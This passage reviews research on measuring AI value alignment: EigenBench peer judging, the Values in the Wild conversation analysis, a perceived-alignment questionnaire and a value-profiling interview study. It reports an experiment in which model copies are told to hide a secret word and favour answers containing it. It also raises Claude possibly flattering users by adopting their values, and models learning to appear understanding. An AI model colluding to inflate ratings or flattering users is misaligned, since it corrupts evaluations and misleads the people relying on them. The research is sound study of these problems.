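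The study's findings about repairs are more useful. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its reply. The researchers had other agents compare its text with its stated values and rewrite it where the two differed. Rewriting the reply twice raised the alignment rate from 0.45 to 0.58, but rewriting the reasoning twice raised it only from 0.43 to 0.44. The rewriting agents used the same detector that produced the final scores, which favours the rewritten text. But in blind comparisons, people also preferred the rewritten replies in 65–68% of the cases where they had a preference.

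A designer could use the same arrangement with the stakeholders' values as the target. This would also address a limitation of both studies. They compare a model only with itself, so a rental agent that openly favoured excluding outsiders, and always excluded them, would have a perfect alignment rate.

### Models that judge each other

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare models' behaviour with any written set of values. The method needs a group of models, a list of scenarios and a constitution, meaning a list of criteria for judging answers. One constitution is about kindness, and its criteria include considering everyone an answer might affect.

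The method has five steps:

1. Two models answer the same scenario without knowing the criteria.
2. A third model, the judge, reads the constitution and comments on each answer separately, without knowing who wrote it.
3. The judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. It does this twice, with the answers in both orders, and contradictory choices count as a tie.
4. After many comparisons, software fits a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and for judges who interpret the criteria differently. From this it calculates what share of its trust each judge gives to each model.
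5. The software combines the judges' trust, giving more weight to judges that score well themselves.

The last step looks circular, but it has a definite solution. If Tᵢⱼ is the share of trust that judge i gives model j, the scores t satisfy:

tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢ × Tᵢⱼ

Suppose there are two models. A gives 0.6 of its trust to its own answers and 0.4 to B's, while B gives 0.8 to A's answers and 0.2 to its own. A's score must then equal 0.6 times A's score plus 0.8 times B's, which makes it twice B's score. Since the scores add up to 1, A gets 0.67 and B gets 0.33. A simple average of the trust A receives from the two models would be 0.7.

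Chang and colleagues convert the results to a scale like chess ratings, on which a model with an equal share of trust scores 1500. Among eight models from 2025, kindness ratings ranged from 1435 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1551 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini's share of trust was about twice Llama's.

These ratings differed from what the models reported about themselves. Grok 4 gave itself 7 out of 7 for kindness but ranked sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest marks of the eight models and ranked third. A designer who relied on models' own questionnaire answers could easily choose a poor one.

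Designers' instructions can also affect the result. The researchers gave each of five models five roles, such as an empathetic or a corporate assistant. The role accounted for 79% of the variation in kindness scores and the underlying model for 21%. This split depends on the roles and models chosen, and more similar roles would have accounted for less of it. In another test, instructing a small Llama model to be loving raised its rating from 1426 to 1579, about as much as retraining it did (1573). For a system like Collab-REC, the instructions to each agent may therefore need as much testing as the choice of model.

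### Whether the judges share a bias

If all the judges have learned the same mistaken idea of a value, they will agree and still be wrong. Models from different companies might all treat warm, polished wording as kindness and mark down a blunt answer that would help more. Weighting the judges by their own scores could make this worse, because the models that best fit the shared idea would get the most influence. The weighting assumes that a model that upholds a value is also a good judge of it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may hold for kindness but not for plain speaking.

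The researchers checked the model judges against seven people, some from their own team. Each person compared answers to about 50 scenarios on the eight criteria for kindness. The researchers then calculated how each judge, human or model, divided its trust among the eight models, and added up the differences between each pair of judges to get a distance. The average distance was 0.313 both between two people and between a person and a model. They concluded that models approximate human judgements about as closely as people approximate each other.

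The published formula for the first figure also counts each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those seven zeros, the average distance between two different people is 0.313 × 49 / 42, or about 0.37, so the people were on average closer to the models than to one another. Chance may explain some of this difference, because each person supplied only about 400 judgements, and random errors in two people's results increase the measured distance more than errors in one person's.

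More importantly, these distances measure how much judges differ but not in which direction. All eight models could differ from the seven people in the same way without changing the average. The study doesn't directly test for a bias that every judge shares.

The researchers did test deliberate favouritism. They told some copies of a model to put a secret word in their answers and to prefer answers that contained it. As they added more of these copies, the copies' ratings rose quickly, but the honest participants' ratings barely changed relative to each other. A preference shared by judges can therefore raise the ratings of participants whose answers match it, and a shared preference for polished wording might do the same unintentionally.

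The judges did well on questions with right answers. Fifteen models judged each other's answers to a graduate-level science test without seeing the solutions, and the resulting ranking put only 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order. Kindness has no answer key, so rankings of it can't be checked in the same way.

The best protection against a bias that the models share is to include human judges, and Chang and colleagues show how to give them a fixed share of the influence over the scores. The designers of the rental system could write the stakeholders' values into a constitution, use real applications as scenarios, and have tenants and landlords judge a sample of the decisions. If the models' judgements consistently differed from the tenants' in one direction, the designers would have found the shared bias.

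### Values in real conversations

Test scenarios may not resemble what people ask a system to do. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues therefore also listed the values that Claude expressed in the conversations from which they extracted users' values. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence a reply, whether or not Claude stated it. They found 3,307 values, of which the most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

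Most of the other values depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. The designers of the COPD app could therefore learn little from an average across all conversations about which values a model would express when a patient asked whether to see a doctor.

The model's values also depended on the user's. In 42.7% of conversations, Claude supported the values that users expressed, and in 5.4% it resisted them. When it supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value about a fifth of the time. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or flattery. The difference matters in a multi-agent system because agents that adopt their users' values could bring those users' conflicts into the system. For example, a landlord's agent and a tenant's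 agent might pursue opposed values even if they run on the same model.

Claude stated its values more openly when it resisted or redirected a user, and these values were mostly about ethics and knowledge, such as preventing harm and intellectual honesty. Designers who want to learn what a model won't do should therefore include requests it ought to refuse in their tests. Rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", which mostly appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, helped the researchers find possible cases of users getting around the model's safeguards.

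The method needs many real conversations, so designers can't use it before launch. Huang and colleagues warn that the Claude models that labelled the conversations may be predisposed to see helpfulness in Claude's replies. Most of the conversations involve Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced. Each conversation involves one person and one model, but groups of models can reach different moral judgements from a single model.

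### Measuring what users perceive

None of these tests measures whether users feel that a system shares their values. Researchers have often asked users about this with questions written for a single study, which makes the results hard to compare. Hegemann and colleagues developed the Perceived Value Alignment Scale to replace such questions. Their paper starts by defining values, unlike most of the 94 alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed. It defines perceived value alignment as how closely a person thinks an agent's values, goals and preferences match their own, after observing what the agent does.

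The researchers collected statements from 79 existing questionnaires on related subjects, such as teamwork between people and AI, and narrowed them down:

| Stage | Statements left |
|---|---|
| Collected from questionnaires | 1,429 |
| After removing repeated, irrelevant and overly specific statements | 274 |
| After seven experts rated their relevance | 106 |
| After removing three that fitted poorly with the rest | 103 |
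| After a first factor analysis | 15 |
| After a second analysis with new participants | 13 |

Factor analysis identifies groups of statements that people tend to answer in similar ways. For the first analysis, about 600 people (the paper gives both 601 and 607) each rated the 106 statements for one of six scenarios. The scenarios included a self-driving car, a travel assistant and a care robot that enforced its purchaser's health goals against the will of the person it cared for. The analysis used the 518 responses that passed checks for careless answering. The second analysis involved 259 people and different scenarios.

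The statements formed two groups. Eight concern **value understanding**, such as whether the system "can put itself in my shoes". Five concern **value manifestation**, meaning how well its actions reflect what the user wants, such as whether it "led me away from what I wanted". People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. To calculate an overall score, researchers reverse the answers to the manifestation statements by subtracting them from 6, average each group, and then average the two results. If a user's answers give a rental agent 2 for understanding and 4.4 for manifestation, its overall score is 3.2. The separate scores are more useful because they suggest that the agent decides well but explains itself badly.

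People answered the statements within each group consistently. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, was 0.89 for understanding and 0.91 for manifestation, out of a maximum of 1.

To check that the scale responds to alignment, the researchers compared two versions of each system. One car waited for oncoming traffic to stop before turning left, and the other took a risk. One travel assistant planned the budget trip to London, England, that the user wanted, and the other planned a trip to London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

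| Comparison | Manifestation | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and risky car | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Right and wrong London | 0.96 | 0.45 |

In the London comparison, the assistant that books the wrong London makes a mistake about geography, which is little evidence about its values. Scores on the scale also rose with trust in the system, with correlations of 0.60 for understanding and 0.64 for manifestation. The strongest correlation, 0.67, was between manifestation and trust in the system's reliability and competence. Hegemann and colleagues expected this and report that the scale passes the standard tests for being distinct from trust. Still, a low score could mean that a system has the wrong values or that it works badly. Designers could separate the two by comparing equally competent versions with different priorities, such as one that books a cheap trip to the right city and one that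 books a low-emission trip there.

### Two factors or two kinds of wording

All five manifestation statements are negative, and all eight understanding statements are positive. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Once the negative statements are reverse-scored, these people would score high on understanding and low on manifestation, whatever they thought of the system. If enough people answered this way, the statements could split into two groups because of their wording alone.

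Hegemann and colleagues don't test for this. They removed people who gave long runs of identical answers, which excludes the most extreme cases but not people with a mild tendency to agree. The first analysis produced one positive manifestation statement, about being able to influence the system's decisions, but they dropped it because it fitted poorly with the others in the second analysis. They had also excluded 56 of the 103 candidate statements for being too closely related to both groups, and some of those may have connected the two.

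The comparisons in the table are some evidence that the distinction is real, because the risky car lowered manifestation much more than understanding. But this difference may arise because people react more strongly to negative statements after watching something go wrong. A better test would add statements with the opposite wording, such as "the outcome matched what I had aimed for" and "the system doesn't understand how its actions affect me". If the first statement grouped with manifestation and the second with understanding, wording could not be the main explanation.

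Designers can use the scale before anyone settles this, if they treat differences between the two scores cautiously. The scale has no norms, so designers can compare two versions of a system but can't tell whether a score of 3.2 is good. A six-statement short form gives nearly the same results, but the researchers tested it only on the data they used to create it. All participants were English speakers from Britain or the United States who watched or read about the systems but didn't use them.

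### When an explanation changes the user's mind

The toolkit that Yun and colleagues used with their 20 chat participants includes a two-hour interview to find out why someone feels understood, which a score can't show. Participants examine the map of their values, rate answers that a model wrote on their behalf, and compare its version of their questionnaire with their own. The interviewer asks them to explain their reaction at each step.

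For the second part, a model answered five questions, such as what the wealthy owe society, in four different ways. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"), without knowing how the model had produced it. Answers based on the month of chats averaged 77%, those based only on the participant's questionnaire scores 73%, those based on random values 51%, and those meant to express the opposite views 35%. A questionnaire that took about 20 minutes therefore did almost as well as a month of conversation. But people judged tone as well as content, so an agent could get a user's views wrong and still sound like them.

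When participants compared the two value profiles without labels, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. Across the values, the model's scores exactly matched the participants' 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time.

In the most worrying result, one participant began to agree with the model's mistaken view of his values after reading its explanation. He had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject, and explained that he didn't think about it. Yun and colleagues see his reaction as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. An agent that explains itself fluently could seem more aligned by changing what users believe about themselves, without changing its actions.

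Hegemann and colleagues raise a related concern about using their scale to train models. A model trained to score higher may learn to appear understanding, so they recommend also measuring its behaviour in ways that don't depend on the user's impression.

### People who never use the system

A travel assistant could satisfy every traveller on the scale while its suggestions drove up rents for local tenants. Those tenants would not appear in the results, because researchers normally ask only the people who use a system. Interviews about a month of chats with the agent also leave out anyone who has never used it. Records of real conversations include tenants only if a traveller or host mentions them, and then only in that person's words.

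The scale could be adapted for tenants. The people who tested it were observers, so showing tenants what the assistant recommends and what happens to the neighbourhood would be close to the original study. Some statements would work as they are, such as the one about whether the system understands how its actions affect the respondent. Researchers would have to replace others, such as the one about how the system interpreted "my input", because tenants give it no input. They would then have to test the new version.

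Tests of behaviour can cover the values of people who don't use the system. Designers can write the tenants' values into the criteria and include scenarios in which a traveller's wishes conflict with those values. They should then ask tenants to judge some of the answers, because a language model may be wrong about what tenants want.
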